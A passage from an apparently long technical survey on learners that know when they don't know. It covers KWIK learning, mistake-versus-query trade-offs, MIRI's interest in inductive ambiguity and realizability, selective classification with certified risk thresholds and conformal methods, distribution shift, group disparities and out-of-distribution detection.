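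A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from those it has seen, whatever the weights are. Since [0,1,1] is [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], it must cost 3 − 1 = 2, and [0,0,0] must cost nothing, so the bottom path costs 14. But no combination of the observed edges gives [0,0,1], so its cost could be anything. The program provisionally assumes it is zero, tries the top path and finds the guess was right. It now has three independent observations, enough to solve for all three weights, and it takes the top path from then on. Each ⊥ adds an observation independent of the earlier ones, so with d features there can be at most d of them.

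The program determined the cost of an edge with features [0,1,1] without ever having crossed one. A KWIK learner does not need to detect novelty, because it outputs ⊥ on an unfamiliar input only if the remaining rules predict different outputs for it.

The program also tries the unknown path when the learner outputs ⊥. That is sensible if the worst outcome is a poor route, but if the unknown edge might be a broken bridge, the program should ask someone instead. The KWIK guarantee covers only the learner's predictions, so the designer has to decide what the program does after ⊥.

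### Eliminating rules

The enumeration algorithm works for any finite hypothesis class with noise-free labels. It keeps the version space as a list of rules. For each input, it computes every rule's answer. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the true label and deletes the rules that were wrong.

The algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. Each time it does, at least two rules on its list give different answers, so at least one of them is wrong and is removed. The list starts with |H| rules and always keeps the true one, so after at most |H| − 1 removals only the true rule is left, and the algorithm never outputs ⊥ again. It also never answers wrongly, because it answers only when all the rules on the list agree, including the true one.

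In the water-sport example, six rules fitted the four labelled days, so the algorithm needs at most five more labels. Suppose it queries day C, which was sunny and warm with a light wind, and learns that the man enjoyed it. Only "sunny", "warm" and "sunny and warm" still fit. They give different predictions for day D, which was sunny but cold, so the algorithm queries that day too. If the man did not enjoy it, "sunny" is ruled out, and the label of a rainy but warm day decides between the other two, for a total of three queries.

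Li and colleagues use the example of a bar owner predicting fights to show how much the hypothesis class can reduce the number of queries. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are. With ten patrons, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different groups can turn up, and a learner that only memorizes outcomes may have to query every one. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89 queries. Even before it has seen a label, it can predict that there will be no fight when all ten patrons come, because the peacemaker must be among them. In this example it actually needs at most 81 queries, because the first one rules out at least nine of the 90 assignments.

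A class can also be infinite and still require few queries. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the learner has to predict the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point. The first observed distance places the hidden point on a circle around the first input. The second gives another circle, leaving at most two candidates where the circles cross. The learner can then answer for every point on the line through the two inputs, because each point on that line is equally far from both candidates. A third query, at a point off the line, identifies the hidden point.

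Noise increases the number of observations a learner needs before it can be certain. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, with failure probability at most δ, the learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it answers ⊥ 185 times on the same input before predicting. For linear rules like those in the path example, Li and colleagues give a bound of d queries without noise and roughly d³/ε⁴ with noise.

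### The cost of never guessing

Suppose that one of 2ⁿ combinations opens a safe and the learner must say of each combination whether it works. The adversary presents the wrong ones first. Each ⊥ eliminates only one combination, so the learner may have to answer ⊥ 2ⁿ − 1 times before it knows which one works, or 1,048,575 times for n = 20. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum point out in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that a learner allowed one mistake never needs to answer ⊥. It answers "no" every time until it is wrong, and then it knows the combination.

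With a safe, that one mistake is trivial. But if the learner has to find the one fatal mixture among a million drug combinations, saying "harmless" until it is wrong would kill somebody. The long series of queries then fairly reflects how little the learner knows, because the label for one combination reveals almost nothing about the others. Other researchers reduce the number of queries by assuming the inputs are i.i.d., or that an adversary controls only some of them.

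The same problem affects richer classes. A conjunction requires several conditions at once, such as "sunny and warm". Li and colleagues note that a learner of conjunctions over n yes-or-no variables can answer "false" whenever it is uncertain and make at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 40, this means at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million queries.

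A conservative concept that accepts only what every remaining rule accepts also answers "false" whenever those rules disagree. All 41 mistakes would then be wrong exclusions, and if the true rule is a conjunction, the learner never wrongly includes anything. Where wrong exclusions do little harm, a conservative learner can therefore achieve with few mistakes what KWIK achieves only with an enormous number of "I don't know" answers. This works only if the learner finds out about its mistakes. In the apple-tasting setting, a learner gets feedback only on inputs that it accepts, just as a cook who throws away every doubtful apple never learns which were good. A conservative learner in that setting would keep rejecting the inputs it was unsure about.

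### A few mistakes for far fewer queries

Sayedi and colleagues studied learners that may make up to k mistakes; KWIK is the case where k is zero. Their algorithm uses the version space but still answers when some of the rules disagree, and requests the label only when the minority is large.

With one mistake allowed and a million rules, the threshold is √1,000,000 = 1,000. If fewer than 1,000 rules disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. Each ⊥ eliminates at least 1,000 rules, whichever side turns out to be wrong, so the learner can output ⊥ at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake means that the true rule was in the minority, so fewer than 1,000 rules survive it. The learner then switches to enumeration, which outputs ⊥ fewer than 1,000 more times, so the total stays below 2,000.

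The proof for k mistakes repeats this argument. The learner starts with a threshold of s = |H|^(k/(k+1)). Before the first mistake, each query removes at least s rules, so there are at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) queries. After it, fewer than s rules remain and the learner can afford k − 1 more mistakes. If the formula already holds for k − 1, the rest takes at most k × s^(1/k) queries, which equals k|H|^(1/(k+1)). Adding the two parts gives

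(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1)).

For k = 0 the formula gives |H|, one more than the exact limit for enumeration, and induction extends the formula to every larger k. With two mistakes and a million rules, for example, there are up to 100 queries before the first mistake, 100 between the first and the second, and 100 after the second.

| Mistakes allowed | Dissenting rules that trigger a query at the start | Maximum number of queries |
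|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 5 | 100,000 | about 60 |
| 19 | none, the majority always decides | 0 |

The last row follows from a simpler argument. A learner that always predicts with the majority of its remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, and a million rules can be halved only 19 times before one is left.

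Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about dropping eggs from a tall building to find the highest floor from which they survive. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor from the bottom up. Someone with two eggs can skip floors with the first and, if it breaks, use the second to check the skipped floors. About 14 drops are then enough for 100 floors. A learner allowed k mistakes corresponds to someone with k + 1 eggs. When one mistake is allowed, adjusting the threshold as the number of rules falls, as in the puzzle's best solution, reduces the number of queries from 2,000 to about 1,400.

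The first allowed mistake eliminates far more ⊥ answers than any later one, but the algorithm cannot control when it happens or how much harm it does. If 999 of the million rules classify a berry as poisonous, the learner would declare the berry safe because the other rules outnumber those 999. The proof also assumes that the learner is told the right answer after every prediction. In the original protocol it sees the truth only after ⊥, so it might never discover its mistake.

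The algorithm is also hard to run, because it has to consult every rule. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method for monotone disjunctions, which are rules that hold if any of certain conditions is present. For example, suppose a patient reacts to any ingredient in an unknown subset of 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, too many to list, but the learner can instead sort the ingredients into harmful, harmless and undecided. It predicts a reaction to any dish with a harmful ingredient, and no reaction to a dish whose ingredients are all harmless. If a dish has no known harmful ingredient and exactly one undecided ingredient, the learner outputs ⊥, and the label shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If two or more are undecided, it predicts a reaction, and if none occurs, it learns that they are all harmless.

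Each mistake thus settles at least two ingredients and each query at least one, so twice the number of mistakes plus the number of queries cannot exceed 100. All the mistakes are false alarms, but they are discovered only if someone eats the dish. A strict KWIK learner would also have to query the dishes with several undecided ingredients, and some of those queries would teach it very little. A reaction to a dish with fifty undecided ingredients, for example, shows only that at least one of them is harmful.

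In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison used learners that combine the KWIK and mistake-bound models in programs that learn from both a teacher's demonstrations and their own exploration.

### Why MIRI took it up

Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent for the strict guarantees they want. KWIK also fits their idea of inductive ambiguity, because a KWIK learner whose hypothesis class includes both rules from the tank example would ask about an American tank in the sun. The learner does not need to assume that future photographs will resemble the training set, so its guarantee still holds if the Soviets start disguising their tanks, as long as the true rule is in its class.

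One advantage of a KWIK learner is that it asks only about inputs that have actually come up. In active learning, a related approach, the learner picks its own questions, and Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that it may ask people about "weird" cases instead of informative ones. The article describes a KWIK learner with 100 experts, each of whom predicts how a person will answer a question. If all the experts with good records agree to within ε, the learner gives their prediction. Otherwise it asks the person and updates the records.

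The method can take a lot of that person's time. Human answers vary, so one answer isn't enough to tell which expert has the right probability. Li and colleagues' method for noisy labels compares the experts' accumulated squared errors on the cases where they disagree. Under their bound, with only two experts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner may need up to about 3,300 disputed cases before it can safely dismiss the worse expert.

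### What stands in the way

Realizability is the most serious obstacle. In a 2016 talk for MIRI, Jessica Taylor said that the true model of the world will realistically never be among a system's hypotheses, because those have to fit inside the system. In the bar example, suppose that Ann and Bob both start fights, although every rule in the class allows only one instigator. The learner queries an evening with Ann and Dee and sees a fight. It then queries an evening with Dee alone and sees none, so it concludes that Ann is the instigator. When Bob and Dee come in, all the remaining rules predict peace, so the learner wrongly predicts peace with full confidence.

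The formal definition does not prevent this. Li and colleagues require the limit on ⊥s to hold even if the true rule is outside the class, but they don't require accurate answers in that case. A learner can therefore stop outputting ⊥ and keep making mistakes. Taylor and colleagues would prefer a learner that detects patterns none of its hypotheses can model and flags its predictions accordingly.

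*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption by letting even the best rule in the class be slightly wrong. It shows that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but that learning can become much slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. With 30 features, a learner would need at most 30 labels in the exact, noise-free case, but could need about a billion if the number doubled with each feature.

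Small errors are so harmful because inference from one input to another can magnify them. Suppose a learner has observed the costs of [1, 0] and [1, 0.01] and must predict the cost of [0, 1]. If costs are exactly linear, the answer is 100 times the difference between the two observed costs. But if each observed cost may be off by 0.01, the difference may be off by 0.02 and the answer by 2. The learner then has to query an input whose cost it could otherwise have worked out.

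The other obstacle is the size of the hypothesis class. Taylor and colleagues write that efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules and linear rules with few dimensions. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the enumeration bound is too large to be useful. Majority voting does not help either, because its limit would be 32 million mistakes and it would require polling all 2^32,000,000 networks, which is infeasible.

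Designers can still build large learners out of small ones. If two KWIK learners cover different kinds of rule, a third can run both and output ⊥ whenever either of them does or their answers differ. When their answers differ, the true label eliminates at least one learner. Li and colleagues give an example in which one learner models the outputs as distances from a hidden number and the other models them as points on a straight line. After two observations, 2 → 2 and 8 → 4, the first predicts 3 for the input 1 and the second predicts 5/3. One more query shows that 3 is correct. Without noise, such a combination of k learners needs at most k − 1 more queries than its members need in total.

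Li and colleagues stacked combinations of this kind four levels deep to build a learner that discovers which variables in an environment influence which others, and the probabilities of each change. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, improved the bounds for linear rules and used them to learn rewards and the outcomes of actions in several structured models of this type. These results cover much more than toy problems, but in each the designers supplied the variables and the general form of the rules, which a system that has to learn what a tank is from raw photographs doesn't have.

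### Taylor's Bayesian variant

Taylor's talk describes an attempt to weaken the realizability assumption. The learner has a prior Q, a probability for each possible rule f, which is wrong in some unknown way. There is also a "true" prior P, and the learner should perform almost as well as if it had known P from the start. This is impossible if Q can be wrong in any way at all, so Taylor assumes a "grain of truth":

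Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f.

The learner may thus underestimate a rule's probability, but by no more than a factor of k. Any outcome with probability q according to Q therefore has a true probability of at most kq. If k is 1,000 and the designers accept one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe, the learner has to act so that its own estimate stays below one in a million. It doesn't need to know which of its beliefs are mistaken. The argument has the same form as Taylor's bound on unnatural burritos, with rules in place of burritos.

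The assumption is equivalent to Q being a mixture of several probability distributions, one of which is right and has a weight of at least 1/k. Arbital's 100 equally weighted experts would be the case k = 100. Ambiguity then means not knowing which component is right, and no component has to predict every label with certainty. But the true distribution must still be in the mixture, and a mixture broad enough to make this plausible may need a very large k. If k were a billion, the learner would have to keep its estimated risk below one in a trillion to meet the same target, so it would probably ask about almost everything.

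Taylor called the work unfinished but reported early results suggesting that a learner can perform well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, including supervised learning from a stream of inputs. Taylor and colleagues added that exact reasoning with such a broad distribution would be intractable, so any practical system would need good approximations.

In her talk, she also points to later work with Ryan Carey. One of their posts, *Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, explains why standard theorems on online learning are poorly suited to such problems. These theorems bound a learner's regret (how much worse it does than a good fixed strategy) by a quantity that grows with the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, the gap is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

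More recent papers also combine a limited number of questions with a guarantee against disaster, without using the KWIK protocol. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities with a limited number of queries to a mentor. The agent assumes that what it learns about one input carries over to similar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies cautious exploration for cases such as driving and surgery, where good performance later cannot make up for a fatal error. It proves that average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, but only for i.i.d. inputs, an assumption that KWIK was designed to avoid.

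## Selective classification and the choice of how much to answer

A learner that must never guess may have to ask about almost every input. Selective classification counts both errors and refusals against a classifier and looks for an acceptable balance between them. It usually assumes that inputs are i.i.d., which KWIK learning does not, but it can handle noisy labels and large neural networks.

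### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a refusal has a loss of c. If the most likely label is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the learner should answer when 1 − p < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half that of refusing. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so the learner refuses. This policy, known as Chow's rule, chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input, so no other policy has a lower average loss.

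The learner does not need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same decision when c is 0.2 because both are above 0.8. The cost of refusing can also vary between inputs, as in the rule given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital might set a higher cost for refusing to classify an emergency patient than a routine one.

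The rule changes more when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral to a doctor 0.2. Answering "ill" then has a lower expected loss than a referral only if the probability of disease is above 80 per cent, and answering "healthy" only if it is below 2 per cent, so the program should refer everyone in between.

In the earlier example of 100 inputs, the first 20 refusals prevented 8 errors and the next 30 prevented 3. If each refusal counts as c = 0.2 errors, the first 20 add 4 to the total loss and remove 8, while the next 30 add 6 and remove only 3. Chow found a general relation of this kind in 1970. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), the slope of the curve that trades errors against refusals equals the rejection threshold. At c = 0.2, the learner would have made one error in every five answers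 on the last inputs it refuses.

The rule is optimal only if the learner knows the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A network that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time will answer inputs that it should refuse. The costs may be just as hard to determine. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ask the reader to imagine assigning a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

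### The risk–coverage curve

A designer who cannot quantify the harm of a refusal can choose from the available trade-offs. Each confidence threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots these pairs. The learner in the earlier example had a selective risk of 12 per cent at full coverage, 5 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and 2 per cent at 50 per cent coverage.

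The curve depends on the confidence score as well as the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Softmax response is the probability the network gives to its most likely label. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much that probability varies. At 60 per cent coverage, the most likely label was wrong for about 10 per cent of the answered images with softmax response and more than 20 per cent with dropout.

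A limit on selective risk can permit answers that Chow's rule would refuse. Suppose a learner answers 80 inputs with a 5 per cent chance of error each and 20 inputs with a 30 per cent chance each. The expected number of errors is 4 + 6 = 10 in 100 answers, which meets a 10 per cent limit. Under Chow's rule with a refusal threshold of 0.1, the learner would refuse the 20 harder inputs. The limit applies to the average, so easy inputs can make up for hard ones. This matters if each input is a patient, because some patients would get answers with a 30 per cent chance of error.

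### Answering where every rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the end of the curve where selective risk is exactly zero. In their consistent selective strategy, the learner answers only if all the rules left in the version space after m labelled examples agree. The enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning applies the same test but continues to learn from each refusal. In selective classification, training ends before the new inputs arrive, so the question is what share of them the learner can answer.

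As with enumeration, the learner never errs if the true rule is in the hypothesis class. No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more inputs. A strategy that answered an input on which two surviving rules disagree could be wrong, because both rules fit all the labels so far and either might be the true one.

Coverage depends on how quickly the examples eliminate disagreement. Consider a set of rules that disagree somewhere on more than a share ε of inputs. They can all survive only if all m examples fall outside the disputed region, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. A class H contains at most 2^|H| such sets, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 2^|H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ. Solving for ε when this probability is δ gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

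coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 93 per cent of inputs and makes no errors. A learner that chooses any rule that fits and answers everything has an error rate of at most about 0.1 per cent, because its bound depends on the logarithm of |H| instead of |H|. If both bounds are close to the truth, the first learner refuses 7 per cent of inputs to avoid errors on 0.1 per cent. This is worthwhile only if an error is at least about 70 times as bad as a refusal.

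El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the coverage bound cannot be improved much in general. In their hard case, each rule accepts a single input, like the combinations of the safe, so a negative example eliminates only one rule. They also show how a learner can answer more inputs by accepting some risk of error. If the learner in the example above answered half of the inputs it would otherwise refuse, its error bound would be about half the bound for answering everything.

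Coverage can fall to zero when the class of rules is infinite. In one example, the rules are straight lines and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one positive and one negative. The region where all lines that fit the training examples agree on "positive" is confined to a polygon whose corners lie on the positive arc. A new point on that arc almost always falls outside the polygon, so the learner abstains on practically every new input, however many examples it has seen. An ordinary learner would find a line between the arcs and make few errors.

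Less awkward data give much better results. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions (clusters that thin out away from their centres), a small number of examples determines the whole version space, and the guaranteed coverage approaches 100 per cent as examples accumulate. The strategy is also practical when the classifiers are lines. For each new input, the learner checks whether a line could separate the positive from the negative examples if the input were labelled positive, and again if it were labelled negative. If both are possible, the learner refuses to answer.

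### Setting a threshold on held-out labels

Zero risk can't be guaranteed when the data are noisy or the true rule is not among the candidates, so Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed to limit selective risk instead. They start with a trained network and a confidence score. The designer chooses the highest acceptable selective risk and a probability of failure δ. An algorithm then sorts held-out labelled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold that meets the target with as much coverage as possible.

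A small sample of answers above a threshold can contain few errors by luck, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the error rate. This bound, b, is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with probability only δ. If there are no errors in n answers, b satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For δ = 0.001, a bound of 2 per cent requires 342 answers without an error. But the algorithm tests several thresholds, and all the bounds must hold together. With 5,000 examples it makes 13 tests, each at a failure probability of δ/13, which raises the number of error-free answers required from 342 to 469.

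The bound the algorithm reports is valid for any network and any confidence score, although with a poor score coverage may be low or the algorithm may miss the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with 93.5 per cent accuracy. They set δ to 0.001.

| Target for selective risk | Selective risk on other photographs | Coverage |
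|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet they guaranteed an error rate of 2 per cent at almost 60 per cent coverage, although they counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. Those networks are now outdated, but recent systems still use the same kind of binomial bound.

### Conformal methods

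Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A designer can turn this into abstention by answering only when the set has a single member. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee on the sets does not limit selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 sets have one member, and the ten sets that miss the true label are all among those 50. The sets contain the true label 90 per cent of the time, but ten of the 50 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 20 per cent.

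Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses, provided that the loss never increases as the threshold rises. Selective classification does not meet this condition, because a higher threshold can remove right answers as well as wrong ones. Angelopoulos (2026) extends conformal risk control to this case in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for a refusal, where α is the target for selective risk. These are Chow's costs with c = α. Every refusal contributes exactly α, so keeping the average loss at or below α also keeps the error rate among answers at or below α.

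The guarantee depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the list of examples, sorted by confidence, when the designer removes any one of them. With n labelled examples, the average loss exceeds α by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1).

For α = 0.1, n = 999 and an average K of 5, the excess is 0.009. If the learner answers half of its inputs, its selective risk could be as high as 11.8 per cent. Angelopoulos expects K to be small in practice, because confident answers tend to be more reliable.

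This result bounds an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a bad threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the chance of a bad threshold to δ. Angelopoulos's guarantee assumes exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than assuming i.i.d. inputs and means that the order of the examples and the new input carries no information. Neither guarantee covers a change in the kind of inputs.

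### The gap to a perfect ordering

These methods choose a point on the curve without improving the curve itself. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with the best one that a classifier of the same accuracy could have. If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of inputs and its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it can answer 80 per cent of inputs without error. At 90 per cent coverage, its accuracy is at most 80/90, or 88.9 per cent. In general, a classifier with accuracy a can answer without error up to coverage a, and beyond that its accuracy at coverage c is at most a/c.

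Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this bound and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. The learner that got 88 of 100 inputs right could have answered 80 of them without an error. It made 4 mistakes on the 80 it actually answered, so its gap at that coverage was 5 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources.

| Source | Effect | Possible remedy |
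|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not determine the label | Repeated labels, where the noise comes from labelling |
| Limited model | The classifier cannot represent a good enough rule | A larger or better network |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers get more confidence than right ones | A better confidence score |
| Small samples | Thresholds and measured error rates vary by chance | More held-out examples |
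| Imperfect training and distribution shift | The network falls short of what it could learn, or meets different inputs | Better training, adaptation to the new inputs |

Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources of the gap overlap. A larger network may both represent the rule better and rank its answers better, so an experimenter cannot always tell which improvement narrowed the gap.

Many designers try to improve abstention by calibrating the classifier, so that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Most standard methods rescale the confidence scores. If the rescaling preserves their order, the 80 most confident answers out of 100 are the same as before, with the same mistakes, so the risk–coverage curve does not change. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, because rescaling changes how many inputs pass a fixed threshold, such as 80 per cent,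 and so moves the learner to another point on the same curve.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can change the order a little, for example by swapping an input that has one strong rival label with an input that has many weak ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested it with three networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Calibration improved considerably, but the gap hardly changed. They advise against histogram binning because it gives all inputs within a range the same score, which leaves their order to chance.

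Ensembles of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. If the five disagree about an input, their average confidence is low even when one of them is certain, so the input ranks lower. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training, helped slightly. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved. In their main experiments, they used synthetic data and images and counted every error equally.

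### What distribution shift does to a certified threshold

A confidence score that orders familiar inputs well may fail on unfamiliar ones. The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photographs more severely, and when they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system. The classifiers made more high-confidence mistakes, which a confidence threshold does not filter out.

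*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how certified thresholds perform when the share of out-of-scope inputs rises. In CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, the classifier has to identify what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that none of the available categories fits. The target was a precision of 0.90, where precision is the share of answers that are right. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25 per cent of the evaluation pool. When the researchers raised this to 30 per cent, precision under the old threshold fell to 0.753, which is a selective risk of almost 25 per cent against a certified limit of 10 per cent.

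This can happen even if the classifier handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose it answers 90 per cent of in-scope requests, gets 95 per cent of those answers right, and wrongly answers half of the out-of-scope requests. Its precision is about 0.92 if 6 per cent of requests are out of scope, but about 0.77 if 30 per cent are.

Reweighting can reliably correct this kind of shift only if someone knows how the traffic has changed. When the researchers knew the new proportions, they resampled the calibration examples to match and reset the threshold. Precision rose to 0.935, but the classifier answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. When another classifier estimated the proportions, coverage was 68.7 per cent, but precision was 0.867, still below the target.

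It does not help at all if the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5 per cent, new labels restored precision to 0.913 at 51.7 per cent coverage. At 10 per cent, no threshold passed and the classifier refused every input. A monitoring system that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic detected a shift of 2.5 per cent within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time.

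The number of labels needed depends heavily on how close the error rate is to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered examples give an 80 per cent chance of certifying a precision of 0.90, which is an error rate of 10 per cent. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a single certificate requires 179 examples. Certifying fifty groups separately at the same error rate requires 450 examples per group, and this rises to 13,407 if the error rate in each group is 9 per cent. A system can therefore meet its target even when its designers have too few labels to show it.

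Saeed and colleagues tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, with a limit of 10 per cent on selective risk. They ran 27 tests on shifted data for each model size. A threshold on the highest probability, certified on held-out labels, exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 tests, and conformal sets exceeded it in 9 to 14. A score trained to predict errors exceeded it in only 3 to 5. They left a measure of novelty out of this score because unfamiliar inputs often led to errors under some shifts but were easy under others. They offer no guarantee for shifts that the calibration data do not cover.

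### Unequal effects on groups

A learner with a selective risk of 5 per cent can also be usually wrong for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested networks on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose in all five as the networks refused more inputs, but the groups did not benefit equally. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from full to half raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the second worst. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

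In one of their medical examples, which resembles the tank story, a network has to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have a diagnosis yet. If the missing tube makes the network confident that such a patient is healthy, a confidence threshold will not prevent the error.

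Refusing doubtful cases can even lower accuracy in such a group. Suppose that among 100 patients the network is right about 40, 15 of them confidently and 25 hesitantly, and wrong about 60, 30 confidently and 30 hesitantly. If it refuses all the hesitant cases, it is right about 15 of the remaining 45, or 33 per cent. Jones and colleagues prove that for many symmetric distributions of confidence, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50 per cent and reduces it if accuracy starts below.

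They also compared each network with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spread them over the groups at random. The real networks were less accurate on the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, was a more promising remedy. Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups from the start, and refusing more inputs improved accuracy in every group. Small gaps relative to the random comparison remained in two collections. The method also requires the designers to know which group each training example belongs to.

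Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on the answered cases and left the harm from refusals for later work. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members will be refused more often. A single threshold can therefore harm one group through confident errors and another through refusals.

Abstention may also be necessary for fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites Schreuder and Chzhen's 2021 result that a classifier required to answer every input cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. It also cites 2024 algorithms by Yin and colleagues that balance refusals between groups. The paper argues that most such methods can neglect small subgroups because they rely on confidence and check only broad groups. It proposes refusing only when the evidence rules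 out every consistent answer, and settling cases from small subgroups with evidence from the larger groups that contain them. This avoids refusing people just because the data include few others like them. But the larger group can be misleading, as it would be for patients with fluid around the lungs and no chest tube.

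## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Certified thresholds failed on the CLINC requests when out-of-scope requests became more common, because the classifier answered many of them confidently. A separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could stop such inputs before they reach the classifier. The detector predicts from an input alone whether it came from a source other than the training distribution.

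In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of change in inputs. A covariate shift alters how inputs look but leaves their labels the same, as when X-rays come from another hospital or people type digits instead of writing them by hand. A semantic shift introduces classes that the training set lacked, as when a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" is shown an aeroplane. Both labels are wrong for the aeroplane, so the classifier should abstain, but a good classifier should usually be able to answer for the X-rays. Most benchmarks test for semantic shift, with novel inputs called "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they do not.

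### Four kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least computation reuses the classifier's confidence. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The detector flags inputs for which the highest of these probabilities, called the softmax response, is low. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the conversion discards information about how large the logits are overall. For example, logits of 6 and 2 give the top class a probability of 98 per cent, and so do logits of 1 and −3, although the second pair is much lower. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead, or the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues nonetheless find softmax response highly competitive.

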